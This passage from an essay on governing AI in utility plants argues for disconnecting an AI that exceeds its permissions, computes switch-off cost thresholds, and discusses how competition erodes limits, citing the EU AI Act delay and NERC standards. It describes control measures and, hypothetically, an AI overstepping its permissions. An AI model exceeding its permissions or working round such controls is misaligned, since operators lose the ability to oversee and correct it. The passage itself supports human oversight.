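An AI that exceeds its permissions should get the strongest response, disconnection, even if it did no harm, because every other limit in the plant depends partly on the AI staying within its permissions. The cause may be a harmless software error, but staff can investigate that while the AI is disconnected.

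A false alarm costs little if the fallback works. Supervised control brings the utility $3 million a year, so a day without it costs about $8,200. A severe event could cost $500 million, so switching the AI off for a day is worthwhile if the chance that it will cause one that day is above about 1 in 61,000. This is only three times the normal daily risk in the example, so mild suspicion is enough to justify switching it off. The threshold would be much higher if the utility had become dependent on the AI.

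Once the AI is saving money, managers are likely to find reasons to delay withdrawing its access, so the utility should write down the triggers for withdrawal before installing it. Where possible, a simple device should carry out the withdrawal. An attacker who learned the triggers could use them to turn the AI off at a bad moment, which is another reason to test the fallback under pressure. After a withdrawal, the AI should regain its access only when staff have found and corrected the cause, even if a month has passed without problems.

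### Whether limits survive competition

All of these limits sacrifice some benefit, so competing companies and governments may loosen them. The delay to the EU's rules looks like an example. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) says the change was discussed in terms of "burden reduction" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness". The reason stated in the regulation is more practical: technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Both may have played a part. Raposo, who thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and says Brussels has only bought itself time. If so, competition has delayed the limits by 16 months without removing them.

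The pressure also varies between industries. A water company's customers usually can't switch to a cheaper rival, so it can move slowly, though it still faces budget limits and pressure from vendors. A power station that sells into a competitive market has a stronger reason to loosen its limits on AI when others do, so voluntary guidance probably won't hold for long there. Binding rules work better because they apply to everyone, and a grid company can't legally gain an advantage by ignoring NERC's standards. But it took the 2003 blackout to make those standards binding, and national rules don't restrain competitors abroad.

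A utility can make its own limits harder to erode. It can set them through equipment, such as the size of a dosing pump, which takes engineering work to change, rather than through software permissions that a manager can change in a minute. It can also require approval to loosen them from a regulator or insurer that gets no share of the savings. And it can make every permission expire after a year, so that the AI goes back to giving advice unless somebody presents fresh evidence for renewal.
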